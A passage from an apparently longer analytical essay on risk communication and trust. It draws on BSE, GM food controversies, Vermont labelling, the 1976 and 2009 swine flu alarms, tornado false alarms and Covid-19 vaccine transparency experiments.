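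Phillips criticised the officials less than many people had expected. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied and had sincerely believed the risk to humans was remote. It found that the agriculture ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. It also found that most of those responsible for dealing with BSE emerged "with credit", and that officials had recognised the probable link to human deaths as early as could reasonably be expected. The Independent had wrongly predicted that the report would condemn Gummer over the burger.

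The inquiry still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that officials were so preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction" that they failed to communicate the possible danger to humans. When the announcement came, the public "felt that they had been betrayed", and confidence in government statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE".

Concealing facts played a smaller part. The Independent reports that Phillips criticised a cover-up in the first six months after the disease was discovered, but found no concealment of information after that. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* nonetheless opened by saying that the government had "misled the public for years" through a policy of "sedation". A reader of that article might well miss the distinction between hiding facts and giving a misleading impression of what they meant,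 and families who had trusted that impression probably did not care much about the distinction.

The silence may also have made beef more dangerous. According to the inquiry, the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions did not hear about the possible risk to humans either. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule protects only cattle has less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord. Defenders of calm messages seldom consider this danger of reassurance, which is separate from its effect on public opinion.

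The evidence about trust is thinner, because the summary of the report gives no survey figures showing how far trust fell or how long it took to recover. People also learned on the same day, 20 March 1996, that beef had probably killed someone and that their government had been wrong about the risk. Even a completely candid government would have lost some trust that day for letting the disease into the food supply. But it would have had much less to take back if it had been saying since 1989 that beef was probably safe but might not be, and that the organ ban was a precaution.

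Phillips drew a stronger conclusion, that only openness can generate trust and that the public should be trusted to respond rationally to it. The new Food Standards Agency adopted the idea immediately. Its chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised never to withhold vital information and said that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", in a statement carried by the trade news site Just Food. BSE is strong evidence that false reassurance damages trust, but the government never tried the openness that Phillips recommended during the crisis itself.

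### The scientist and the potatoes

By the time Phillips reported, Britain was in the middle of another argument about food, this time over genetically modified (GM) crops. These carry genes that scientists have inserted with the recombinant DNA techniques that worried the biologists at Asilomar. The first GM product in British supermarkets, a cheap tomato purée, caused little trouble. Sainsbury's and Safeway sold it from February 1996 with a label saying that it came from modified tomatoes, and shoppers bought it in large quantities.

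On 10 August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, appeared on the television programme *World in Action*. He had fed rats potatoes carrying a snowdrop gene that makes an insect-killing protein, and said the rats had grown less well and had weaker immune systems. He added that it was unfair to use fellow citizens as guinea pigs. Within days the institute suspended him and stopped him speaking about the work.

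Coverage peaked six months later, in February 1999, after about 20 scientists from several countries had publicly supported him. Newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and when Downing Street said that Tony Blair was happy to eat GM products, the *Daily Mirror* printed a picture of him as Frankenstein's monster. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the experiments and found them too flawed in design and analysis to support any conclusion.

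The delay suggests that the institute's treatment of Pusztai alarmed people at least as much as his experiments on rats did. Suspending a scientist who has just issued a warning could easily look like concealment, and Kasperson and colleagues expected a resignation on grounds of conscience to have a similar effect.

The coverage was heavy enough for Parliament's science office to commission a report on it. Durant and Lindsey (2000) wrote the report, and social psychologists at the London School of Economics collected and analysed the newspaper data. The unease also had causes outside the press. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing based on publicly funded research, describes the subject as a "slow burn" that academics had been studying since 1995. It attributes the crisis partly to regulators whose remit was too narrow and officials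 who misunderstood what worried the public. HSE similarly concluded that journalists respond to their readers' concerns as well as shaping them.

Retailers acted before the science was settled. The frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998. In the spring of 1999, Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Tesco and the manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé promised to do the same. Shops also stopped selling the purée. Acceptance had collapsed within months, at least among the companies that had to guess what their customers would tolerate.

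### Measuring before, during and after

Researchers can seldom test the social amplification of risk framework on a real alarm, because they would need to start their surveys before anyone knows an alarm is coming. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, happened to have attitude data from before the surge of reporting in spring 1999, and they collected more during and after it.

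Perceived risk rose and fell with the amount of coverage, much as the framework would predict. People also came to see fewer benefits in GM food, and this view persisted after the coverage faded. Trust in the institutions that were supposed to protect the public did not change.

The lasting loss of perceived benefit may have mattered more than the temporary fear, as it apparently did for nuclear power after Fukushima. British shoppers had little reason to see benefits in a product such as GM soya, since it neither tasted better nor saved them money. A pollster who asked only about danger a year after the alarm might have concluded that the alarm had done no damage.

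The result for trust is harder to interpret. It suggests that alarming news about a technology need not reduce trust in its regulators, but that trust may have had little room to fall, because the surveys began after BSE had damaged confidence in official statements about food. Frewer and colleagues also measured trust in the regulators, not in the scientist, campaigners and newspapers that raised the alarm, so the study cannot show whether Pusztai or his supporters gained credibility by doing so. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the coverage, although it is hard to think of another cause for the rise and fall in perceived risk.

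Three years later the Royal Society itself caused alarming headlines. Its February 2002 report found no evidence that GM crops harmed people, but discussed possible dangers that needed more study. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Fears for babies from GM milk" and the *Guardian*'s was "British scientists turn on GM food". In *GM food*, an opinion piece for the magazine *spiked*, Gilland (2002) accused the society of emphasising hypothetical worries to improve its public standing.

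Gilland was a committed critic, and an honest scientific body would have discussed those uncertainties whatever its motives. If the society hoped to gain trust, Gilland gives no evidence that it succeeded or failed. But the headlines show how newspapers can treat a qualified warning. Although the society had reported that it found no evidence of harm, newspapers led with the harm it could not rule out.

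### Does trust come first?

In the summer of 2003 the government tried openness on a larger scale, with a national debate called GM Nation?, organised by an independent board. People held about 675 meetings in town halls, libraries and village halls, and around 37,000 sent in questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and the board reported widespread mistrust of the government and of the large biotechnology companies.

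The participants had volunteered, and people with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer for a discussion of GM crops. A national survey that year, directed by the psychologists Nick Pidgeon and Wouter Poortinga, found the public much less decided. Of 1,363 people, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it, and most of the rest took neither side.

The board had anticipated the problem and recruited 77 ordinary people who had not been involved in the issue. They met, spent two weeks finding out about GM food for themselves, and met again. What they learned had made them more cautious overall by the second meeting. They were more worried about the risks, although they also saw more promise in medical uses and in crops for poor countries. In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize under strict conditions, but its manufacturer, Bayer, gave up on it within weeks.

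Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* treats the debate as part of a wider change in which people no longer defer to official judgements and governments respond by inviting them to take part. This response assumes that a government can win consent by first winning trust. Most advice on risk communication assumes the same, and Pidgeon and Poortinga are among the few who tested it.

Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) describes a questionnaire in which 396 people in Britain judged how good and bad events involving GM food would affect their trust. Bad events had the larger effect, as Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts and as he had found for nuclear power. But the effect also depended on people's existing views, with opponents of GM food giving bad news much more weight than supporters did. Some of the apparent weakness of trust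 therefore comes from the ordinary habit of believing news that fits one's opinion.

*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) uses three sets of British survey data to compare two explanations of why people who trust the regulators of GM food are also more likely to accept it. In the first, trusting the regulator leads a shopper to believe the food is safe and useful, and therefore to accept it. In the second, the shopper starts with a general feeling about GM food, and someone who dislikes it will therefore call it risky, see little benefit in it and distrust whoever allows it.

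Surveys taken at one time cannot directly show which attitude came first, but the two explanations predict different patterns. If trust changes beliefs about risk and benefit, trust and those beliefs should still be correlated among people who find GM food equally acceptable. If a general feeling produces all these answers, most of the correlation should disappear once researchers control for that feeling.

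The data fitted the second explanation better. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found GM food, rather than causing them to accept it. Feelings about GM food accounted for much of the connection between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a message will build trust and that trust will then bring acceptance. A regulator could publish every uncertainty it knew of and still gain no trust from people who dislike GM food. A campaign that made people like the food more might raise trust in the regulator, even if it never mentioned the regulator. Some of the trust that pollsters record may be little more than approval of the technology.

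This conclusion calls for caution, because people's general feeling about a technology could itself come partly from years of dealing with honest or evasive institutions. Researchers who survey people at a single moment would then mistake an effect of earlier trust for a cause of trust. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Frewer's findings. If trust simply followed people's view of GM food, it should have fallen in the spring of 1999, when they saw more danger and less benefit. Perhaps trust was already too low to fall, or perhaps a few weeks of headlines changed what people said about the risk without changing how they felt about the food. The two studies can both be right if attitudes to the technology explain why one person trusts a regulator more than another does, but only an episode like BSE changes trust across the whole country.

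GM food may also be an unusual case. Among British adults, an emotional dislike of it and a belief in the sanctity of food correlate much more strongly with rejecting the technology than distrust of institutions does. Trust might matter more for a technology that people feel less strongly about.

### Labels in Vermont

An American study appears to show a clear success for openness. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring food companies to label GM products as "produced using genetic engineering", or partially so. The law took effect on 1 July 2016. Many scientific organisations opposed compulsory labels, and critics feared that shoppers would take them as a warning. President Obama signed a federal law overriding Vermont's before the end of July, but labelled packets stayed on the shelves for months.

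Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States. Interviewers telephoned Vermonters three times before the labels appeared and twice afterwards, and an online survey covered the other states in the same months. Both surveys measured opposition or concern on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the strongest.

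| Average score | Before labels | After labels | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vermont (opposition) | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.24 |
| Rest of the US (concern) | 3.23 | 3.27 | +0.04 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the other states to estimate what would have happened in Vermont without labels. Concern elsewhere rose by 0.04 points while opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24, so the estimated effect of the labels is a fall of 0.28 points. Allowing for age, income, politics and other characteristics made little difference.

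Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19 per cent fall in opposition, is larger because it comes from a model that also allows for a separate trend in each place. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, from 3.74 in March 2014 to 4.01 in March 2016. The model assumes that this rise would have continued without labels, which gives an estimated effect of 0.59 points. Dividing this by Vermont's predicted score after labelling, 3.08, gives 19 per cent. A fall is usually calculated by dividing by the score expected without labels, here about 3.67, which gives 16 per cent. The simpler estimate of 0.28 points comes to about 7 per cent. These percentages measure changes in the opposition score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

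The choice of dates matters even more. Opposition in Vermont dropped to 3.47 in November 2016, but by March 2017 it was back at 3.72, almost exactly its level three years earlier. The national average was 3.19 in both of those months. Comparing only March 2014 with March 2017 would show practically no effect. The result depends heavily on one high score just before the labels and one low score soon after, and because only one state was involved, some other local event could have caused either score.

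The two surveys also measured different things. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, which measures acceptance. People elsewhere said how worried they were that GM food would be a health hazard in the next two weeks, which is closer to perceived risk. Kolodinsky and Lusk's method removes any fixed difference between the questions, but it still assumes that the answers would otherwise move together. That is a strong assumption, because in Britain perceived risk fell back after the 1999 alarm while perceived benefit did not recover.

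Even allowing for these objections, the labels did not set off the increase in opposition that their critics had feared, and they may have reduced opposition for a while. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels might have given people a sense of control or more trust, but they measured neither. Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, reported another idea of Lusk's, that shoppers who saw the label on a brand they liked may have decided that if the company was comfortable with the ingredients, they could be too.

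A label is also a very mild disclosure, because it identifies what is in the packet without describing any danger, let alone a worst case. Vermont's legislature passed its law without a ballot campaign, so no one was spending heavily to tell voters what the labels meant. In Europe, rules requiring labels on food with modified soya or maize took effect in September 1998, weeks after Pusztai's broadcast, but they did not prevent the alarm of the following spring. British shoppers had been buying labelled tomato purée for two years by then, and once they were frightened, they could use the label to avoid it.

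## Swine flu alarms that did not come true, 1976 and 2009

British ministers spent six years playing down a cattle disease that turned out to kill people. American health officials did the opposite in 1976, when they prepared the whole country for a deadly influenza pandemic that never came. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that killed far fewer people than many experts had feared. Officials who issue such warnings risk the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust officials less, or respond less to later warnings, after a warning that does not come true.

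### An outbreak at an army camp

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the one who died.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg's inquiry for the next administration's health secretary, explains why this worried the CDC. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to the virus. Leading experts also assumed that a pandemic followed whenever the proteins on a flu virus changed this much, and they believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide.

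Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives a figure of more than 200. But doctors had confirmed only 13 cases of illness, and by March nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

### From 2 per cent to "will"

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March 1976. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not discuss these figures, but they agreed that manufacturers should produce a vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memorandum that reached President Gerald Ford. The estimates changed quickly over the next two weeks.

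| Date in 1976 | Source | How likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March | Most advisers, privately | 2 to 20 per cent |
| 13 March | Sencer's memorandum | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | Health secretary David Mathews, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Ford, in public | "a very real possibility" |

Some advisers may have thought a repeat of 1918 even less likely than their figures imply. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that they applied their figures separately to the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. The chance of both would then be 4 per cent if each was 20 per cent, or one in 2,500 if each was 2 per cent. In his note, Mathews treated both as certain and doubled the American death toll of 1918, because the population had doubled.

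Mathews had asked how likely a pandemic was, and an aide had told him the probability was unknown. Mathews later said that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had seemed too low to spend money on. Sencer heard a similar argument from a colleague, who imagined people learning that officials had made a vaccine and then "put it in the refrigerator". One of Ford's advisers called the memorandum "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president turned it down. All of them expected more blame for missing a disaster than for preparing for one that didn't happen.

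*Reflections*, the inquiry's closing chapter, puts much of the blame on doctors' reluctance to use numbers. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give Ford a probability. They thought precise figures would be unscientific and mislead lay people. Without a figure, Ford had nothing to revise when months passed without a second outbreak. He had heard in March that a pandemic was possible, and in July Cooper told him it still was. An adviser who had started at 20 per cent could have lowered the estimate to 5.

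Another adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked in March what evidence would make officials stop and stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have made the vaccine at once but started injections only after a second outbreak of a given size. The government could then have warned people just as early, and everyone would have known what would make it go further or hold back.

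### Forty million vaccinations

On 24 March Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child". He admitted that no one knew how serious the threat was, but the scale of the plan suggested more confidence. The same evening, CBS News reported that some doctors and officials privately considered the programme premature. Sources inside the CDC had told the network it was "a crazy program", and some of its journalists concluded that Ford must have political motives. Neustadt and Fineberg found that he did not. The journalists therefore suspected Ford's motives before anyone could know whether the pandemic would come.

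A Gallup poll published on 31 August found that 93 per cent of Americans had heard of the programme and 53 per cent intended to be vaccinated. Cooper had told Congress he wanted 95 per cent vaccinated. Injections began on 1 October, and ten days later three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving them. Nine states suspended vaccination.

The CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some would inevitably die soon after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg think it should have said so beforehand. In polls, the share of people who intended to be vaccinated gradually fell, but weekly injections rose from 2.4 million to 6.4 million over the next month as more states started their programmes.

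In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Other states reported cases, and a quick survey of neurologists suggested that vaccinated people faced a higher risk. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season.

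*Reflections* puts the risk of death from this side effect at about one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths. In a severe pandemic, that risk would have been worth taking. But the CDC had found only one new human case of swine flu that it could not trace directly to pigs, so it could not argue that the vaccine had prevented a disaster.

### What the false alarm cost

Doctors, journalists and members of Congress remembered the programme as a "fiasco" or a "disaster". A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, but had now "lost its innocence". *Reflections* predicted that when the agency next proposed something new in preventive medicine, people would accuse it of crying "wolf". Cooper lost his post when the new administration took office, partly because the administration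 wanted to be seen making a fresh start in health.

The effect on everyone else was probably smaller. Neustadt and Fineberg thought it might have been positive on balance, because millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information. Gallup asked about awareness and intentions, not trust in the CDC, so the case is better evidence about people who dealt with the agency than about the general public. Even among the people who dealt with it, disappointment had several causes, including the side effect, a long dispute over insurance and the discovery that experts disagreed. The CDC's reputation might have suffered less if the pandemic had failed to arrive without these other problems.

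### A milder pandemic than expected

A new H1N1 swine flu virus appeared in April 2009, and on 11 June WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic. Harvey Fineberg, the physician who co-wrote the 1978 swine flu inquiry, later chaired the review of WHO's response.

WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the review committee's report, says that of 899 patients in hospital in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. In August 2009, scientific advisers to the American president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle and upper figures in that range turned out to be about five times too high. Still, children were seven times and working-age adults 12 times more likely to die from the virus than from flu in a typical season.

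Chan's declaration was correct by WHO's official definition of a pandemic, which depended on how widely a disease had spread, not how severe it was. But a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and anyone who had read that page could easily take the declaration as a forecast of mass death. WHO had changed the wording before the declaration, as the new virus was emerging, but had not announced the change. That made people suspect it had altered the definition to fit the virus.

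The accusations peaked in June 2010, when Cohen and Carter published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ. They reported that key advisers on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the advisers' guidance, and that WHO had never publicly disclosed these ties. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), cited an estimate that vaccines alone had earned companies $7 billion to $10 billion.

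Later that month the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which brings together members of national parliaments, passed a resolution titled *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). The resolution accused WHO of vastly overestimating the danger, and accused health authorities more generally of wasting public money and causing "unjustified fears". It also objected that WHO was still keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret.

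Chan replied that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story blamed rigid plans and the change of definition rather than a conspiracy.

Fineberg's committee found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, and pointed out that WHO had delayed the declaration instead of rushing it. These findings call for some caution because WHO set up the committee, but its members took testimony in public and had free access to internal documents. They also agreed with part of the criticism. Five members of the emergency committee and one of its advisers had declared possible conflicts of interest, which WHO published only after the pandemic ended. WHO had kept the emergency committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure,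 but Fineberg's committee concluded that this secrecy made people think WHO had something to hide.

The BMJ's findings and the committee's can both be true, because an adviser can have an undisclosed tie that doesn't change any decision. But when a forecast proves too high, people have a reason to look for motives, and a hidden payment is then much more damaging than one disclosed at the start.

PACE's fear that confidence in health advice would fall was a prediction, not a survey result. The unused vaccine in Britain and France is poor evidence of distrust, because governments had to order it before they knew how severe the disease would be.

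### Why one quiet winter proves little

Suppose a health agency puts the chance of a deadly pandemic this winter at 10 per cent, while a critic puts it at 1 per cent. The chance of no pandemic is then 90 per cent if the agency is right and 99 per cent if the critic is. If the winter passes without a pandemic, someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right should lower the agency's chance of being right from 50 to 48 per cent. If a pandemic comes, they should raise it to 91 per cent.

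Repeated false alarms are more informative. After ten separate warnings of a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic, none of which came true, the same person's confidence in the agency should fall to about 28 per cent. After 30 such warnings, it should fall to about 5 per cent.

Audiences often judge a single warning more harshly than this, sometimes with good reason. In 1976 the public never heard the advisers' odds, and many people would take "a strong possibility" to mean more than one in ten. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that in 2009 "uncertainty was not communicated". The downsides of a false alarm are also easier to see than the benefit of having been prepared for something that didn't happen.

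Fineberg's committee argued that critics should judge WHO only by what it could have known at the time. That standard is fair, but it helps an agency much more if the agency stated its odds when it raised the alarm. Without those odds, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable precaution from an exaggeration.

A warning is easier to check if it has a deadline. "A pandemic will come by spring" is false if spring arrives without one. That outcome doesn't make "There is a one-in-ten chance by spring" false, but the forecast has expired, and repeating it for the following year is a new forecast. If a warning has no date, a year without a pandemic hardly counts against it, although listeners may assume a deadline and lose patience when it passes.

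If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of a disaster by a fixed date also falls with each safe year. If someone gives an even chance of disaster within ten years and five pass safely, the chance for the remaining five is about 29 per cent. A speaker who still gives an even chance of disaster by the original date has therefore raised their estimate of the yearly risk. The same arithmetic applies to dated forecasts about AI.

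### Evidence from tornado warnings

Pandemic warnings are too rare for a good test of the cry-wolf effect, but American forecasters issue tornado warnings often. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75 per cent of them are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) used a regression to compare tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings with no tornado. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. This suggests that false alarms can lead to deaths by making people less likely to take shelter, although areas with many false alarms might also differ in ways the model missed.

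Trust may be part of the explanation. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues matched survey answers from people in one region with records of warnings and tornadoes. People's views of the warning system's accuracy depended partly on the errors they had actually experienced. Those who thought the system made more mistakes trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action after a future warning.

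Lim and colleagues found almost the opposite in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real ratio in their county. Neither the real ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take it.

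False alarms seem unlikely to make residents ignore warnings if they don't know how often local warnings fail. People who say they take shelter may not always do so, in which case casualty records are the better guide. But casualty records don't show what people believed, so it remains plausible but unproven that false alarms lead to deaths by making people distrust warnings.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they will then miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that these two changes had about equal and opposite effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives by waiting for either more or less evidence. The effects may not balance for pandemics. If a missed pandemic could kill a million people, many false alarms would be justified, provided people still responded to the next warning. Tornado studies are of limited use in predicting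 whether people would respond, because most people hear many tornado warnings and very few pandemic warnings.

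## Vaccines: what disclosing harms does to trust and uptake

In 1976 American officials explained that some elderly people would inevitably die soon after a flu shot, but only after such deaths had frightened the public. Health authorities again had to decide how much to say at the start about the possible harms of Covid-19 vaccines. This time researchers could test the options by randomly assigning people different messages. That let them separate the effect of a message from the effect of the harm it describes, which nobody could do during the mad cow crisis.

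### More trust, less willingness

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), political scientists at Aarhus University in Denmark, compared openness with reassurance in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Their experiments included more than 13,000 people, about half Danes and half Americans, in nationally representative samples. Some participants read vague statements about a vaccine, while others read specific ones that disclosed either its good or its bad features. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

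People who read about a vaccine's bad features were less willing to take it, but they trusted health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered their trust in the authorities and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

The result resembles the invented survey about the city water system, in which trust in the chief scientist rose while support for the system fell. It also undermines the usual defence of reassurance, that giving up some candour gets more people vaccinated. In this experiment, vague messages lowered trust in officials without increasing vaccine acceptance. Aarhus University's press release, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, goes further and says that vague messages reduced acceptance, but the paper's abstract says only that they did not increase it.

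Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded from British surveys that trust in the regulators of genetically modified food mostly reflects how people feel about the food. That cannot be the whole explanation for vaccines, because the message put people off the vaccine but raised their trust in the authorities. What an institution says can apparently change how much people trust it, even when the news about its product is bad.

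Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues that health authorities should accept a short-term drop in willingness to be vaccinated. In the press release, he says that hesitancy caused by disclosed facts is "reason-based", so officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having. People who suspect deception are harder to persuade with such explanations. He also considers trust the most important influence on vaccine acceptance, and expects authorities to need it for booster doses and the next health crisis.

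This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes that the extra trust will last, and one message's effect in an experiment is weak evidence for that. Delay is also risky in an epidemic, because someone who waits six months for a vaccine may catch the disease in the meantime. The drop in willingness to get vaccinated may at least be temporary. Gavi's *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* describes research in England that found people's views of Covid-19 vaccines could change over time. However, Health Policy Watch points out that the researchers did not test any way of communicating, so the study cannot show that openness changed anyone's mind.

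*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and of this group, 61 per cent felt that important information was missing. But when participants ranked sample messages for trustworthiness, a fully open one did no better than one that left out the harms. People may want more information and still not notice when a message leaves it out.

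### Balanced and persuasive texts

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, found smaller effects. They took two official texts written to persuade, one about Covid-19 vaccines and one about building a nuclear power plant in Britain, and rewrote each to inform readers without urging a choice. The new versions gave benefits and risks, stated uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

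In April 2021 nearly 2,000 unvaccinated British adults under 50 read one of the two vaccine texts. Another 1,034 adults later read one of the nuclear texts. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine information is trustworthy | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Producers of the vaccine text are trustworthy | 5.16 | 5.28 |
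| Nuclear information is trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Producers of the nuclear text are trustworthy | 4.35 | 4.63 |

Only the differences for nuclear power were statistically significant, and even those were small. The pattern was clearer when participants were grouped by their existing views, and it was similar for both topics. People who already disliked vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. People with favourable views trusted both about equally, although the keenest supporters of vaccination, about 14 per cent of the sample, slightly preferred the persuasive text. Most participants in the vaccine study already thought vaccines were safe and effective, which helps to explain why the average hardly changed.

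The balanced vaccine text did not reduce people's intention to have the vaccine. Both of Kerr and colleagues' main texts mentioned serious side effects such as blood clots and called them extremely rare. The balanced text added trial results, the frequency of common side effects and the unknown duration of immunity. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when officials leave out the worst harm, so its result does not necessarily conflict with Petersen's. In the first of two other British experiments, *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* likewise found that detailed trial results made no significant difference to people's concern about side effects or their intention to have the vaccine.

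For nuclear power, the persuasive text produced more support for the plant than the balanced text did, even though readers trusted the persuasive text less. Every group read a text, so Kerr and colleagues cannot tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. Either way, a communicator who cares only about acceptance still has a reason to be one-sided, at least with readers who have no grievance against that communicator.

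The texts also had no named source, so participants had to judge the "producers" from the writing alone. Nevadans who saw the nuclear industry's adverts already had firm opinions of the industry. Balance brought a small gain for an unknown writer, and might bring less for one who is known and distrusted.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Officials who want to be open often cannot say exactly how large a risk is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of admitting such uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone given the unemployment text read that an official report had estimated that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw a vague caveat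 that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, but did not significantly reduce their trust in it or in the people who produced it. The caveat reduced trust in both. In three further online experiments, vague caveats again lowered trust in the number but usually not in the source. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, a range slightly reduced trust in the number and made practically no difference to trust in the source.

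They also tested the wording on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a live article saw the unemployment rate given as "3.9%", as "an estimated 3.9%" or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, the range again made the figure seem less certain without affecting trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from 10,519 people who read Covid-19 statistics.

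Judging by these findings, the doctors who refused to give President Ford odds for a swine flu pandemic would probably have lost less credibility than they feared if they had given a rough range. But van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present, which someone could in principle measure more accurately, and most of their ranges were fairly narrow. A forecast that the chance of disaster is "between 2 and 20 per cent" concerns the future, and readers might take such a wide range as a sign that the experts know very little.

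Admitting uncertainty may help most when the information later changes. In experiments with hypothetical announcements about Covid-19 vaccines, people who first heard a confident message lost trust and became less willing to be vaccinated when they then received conflicting information. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected against this effect. It might also have protected British ministers when they spoke about the safety of beef.

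### "A small number of reports"

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the US Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six recent recipients developed a rare and dangerous blood clot in the veins of the brain. The pause is an example of quick disclosure because the agencies acted within weeks of the vaccine's introduction and announced their reason at once.

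Surveys about the pause could show a loss of confidence or almost none, depending on which vaccine the questions covered. Mishra and Dexter (2024) asked both kinds of question in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. Between 19 and 23 April, they showed the CDC's web page about the pause to 271 unvaccinated adults with neutral or negative feelings about Covid-19 vaccines, and to another 286 drawn from unvaccinated adults generally.

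| Answer | Neutral or negative group | General group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine is safe | 47% | 49% |
| No change in confidence in Covid-19 vaccines generally | 67% | 68% |
| No change in intention to have the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 76% | 74% |

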